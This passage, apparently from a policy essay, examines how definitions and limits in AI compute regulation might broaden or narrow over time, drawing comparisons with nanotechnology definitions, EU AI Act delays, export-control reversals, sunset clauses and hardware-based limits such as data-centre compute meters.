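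Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, accepted that the controls have real drawbacks, but objected to treating them as inherently authoritarian and asked critics for a better design. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, noted that countries would still have to trust the people who write the classification rules. Much of the plan's future scope would depend on those people because they would decide what counted as an AI chip.

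### Definitions of nanotechnology

The American definition of nanotechnology was broad from the start. It covers work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and it helped to organise research funding. Including too many fields does a funding programme little harm, and scientists have a reason to describe their work so that it qualifies. A ban that used the same definition would cover chip-making, much of chemistry and some of biology.

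In 2011 the European Commission recommended a definition of "nanomaterial" for use in safety rules. It covered any material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measured between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension, whether the particles were natural, accidental or manufactured. The definition therefore included pigments and fillers that industry had used for decades, including some forms of carbon black and silica.

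Counting particles by number makes the definition broader than it sounds. Suppose half the particles in a powder are spheres 50 nanometres across and the other half are spheres of the same material 1,000 nanometres across. Each small particle has (50/1,000)³, or one eight-thousandth, of the mass of a large one. The powder counts as a nanomaterial even though only about 0.01 per cent of its mass is at the nanoscale. This is sensible because tiny particles may be harmful in small amounts, but it has nothing to do with molecular manufacturing. A one-kilogram object from a nanofactory would not be a nanomaterial under this definition, because it would not be made of loose particles.

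The Commission narrowed the definition in 2022. It kept the 50 per cent figure but limited the definition to solid particles and removed an option to use a lower percentage in special cases. European cosmetics law uses another definition, which covers only intentionally made materials that don't dissolve or break down easily. Regulators can therefore fit a definition to a particular danger, though a company may have to check the same powder against several definitions.

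Disapproval of molecular manufacturing didn't spread to the rest of nanotechnology either. In 2003, while newspapers wrote about grey goo, Congress authorised about $3.7 billion for nanotechnology research over four years. Many researchers protected their funding by distancing themselves from Drexler's ideas. If anything, the alarm narrowed what respectable scientists would study while the wider field grew.

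### Rules that became narrower or later

The European Union recently delayed one part of its AI Act and expanded another. Most of the act's duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. That summer the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, largely because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready. The duties remain in the act, and the amending law also added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material. A simple count of broader and narrower rules would miss much of what happened.

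BIS has withdrawn or eased several rules that have little to do with AI. Miller & Chevalier report that in September 2025 BIS withdrew most of a rule restricting exports of civilian firearms, including a presumption against sales to 36 countries. It also eased controls on exports to Syria that month, and on some small drones in January 2026. The government had relaxed its encryption controls about 25 years earlier.

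These cases show that restrictions can be reversed. But most of the reversals had powerful supporters, such as manufacturers, foreign governments or the president. People who want to modify a graphics card at home, or publish a paper on efficient training, have much less influence. A strict limit on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money, and they would constantly press for exceptions. Gradual weakening may therefore be a greater risk than expansion for the main limit on large training runs, while the less prominent restrictions on hobbyists and researchers could grow with little opposition.

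### Limits on expansion and what they cost

Exemptions can spare people a rule was never meant to affect, but evaders can pretend to qualify for them. If gaming cards are exempt, a buyer who wants them for AI has a reason to claim to be a gamer. Exemptions also take work to administer. Volokh, in *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, warned that a careful intermediate rule can be abandoned because officials and courts find it too burdensome to apply. His example was the obscenity exception to American free speech protection, which the Supreme Court came within one vote of eliminating, partly because judges found the test so hard to use. An AI rule with too many exemptions might likewise be replaced by a simpler one that covered far more or far less.

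Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a power, but don't guarantee that it will end. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 set 16 surveillance provisions to expire in 2005, and Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the others, on access to business records, lasted through several renewals until 2020. An expiry date would also weaken enforcement of an AI treaty, because a government could keep chips hidden until inspections stopped.

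A fixed definition tells people what the law will cover, but developers can design around it, and better methods make it obsolete. Legislators could instead write a schedule into the law, so that the threshold fell by a set factor every year without giving an official any discretion. The schedule would depend on a forecast. If the law assumed that compute needs fell by a factor of *s* each year and they really fell by a factor of *r*, then after *t* years the threshold would be too high by a factor of

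(*r* / *s*)ᵗ.

If the assumed fall were threefold a year and the actual fall sixfold, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years. If the rates were reversed, it would be eight times too low, and the law would needlessly cover many developers.

Governments can also build limits into the equipment. Volokh suggested that a city could buy street cameras that didn't work with face-recognition technology, so that full surveillance would require new ones. Inspectors of AI data centres could install meters that measured how much computing took place but could not read what users wrote. A later government would have to replace the meters to read it. But the inspectors would have more trouble distinguishing a forbidden training run from ordinary use.

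Constitutional rights can make a modest rule easier to accept. Volokh argued that gun owners would have less reason to oppose registration if the courts reliably protected them from confiscation. Similarly, a firm right to publish AI research and to own an ordinary computer might reassure people who could tolerate inspections of large data centres. Because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its ruling on encryption, it is unclear how much protection American researchers have now. But if courts did protect publication, researchers could keep improving methods that let developers do more with fewer chips, and the limit on large data centres would lose its effect sooner.
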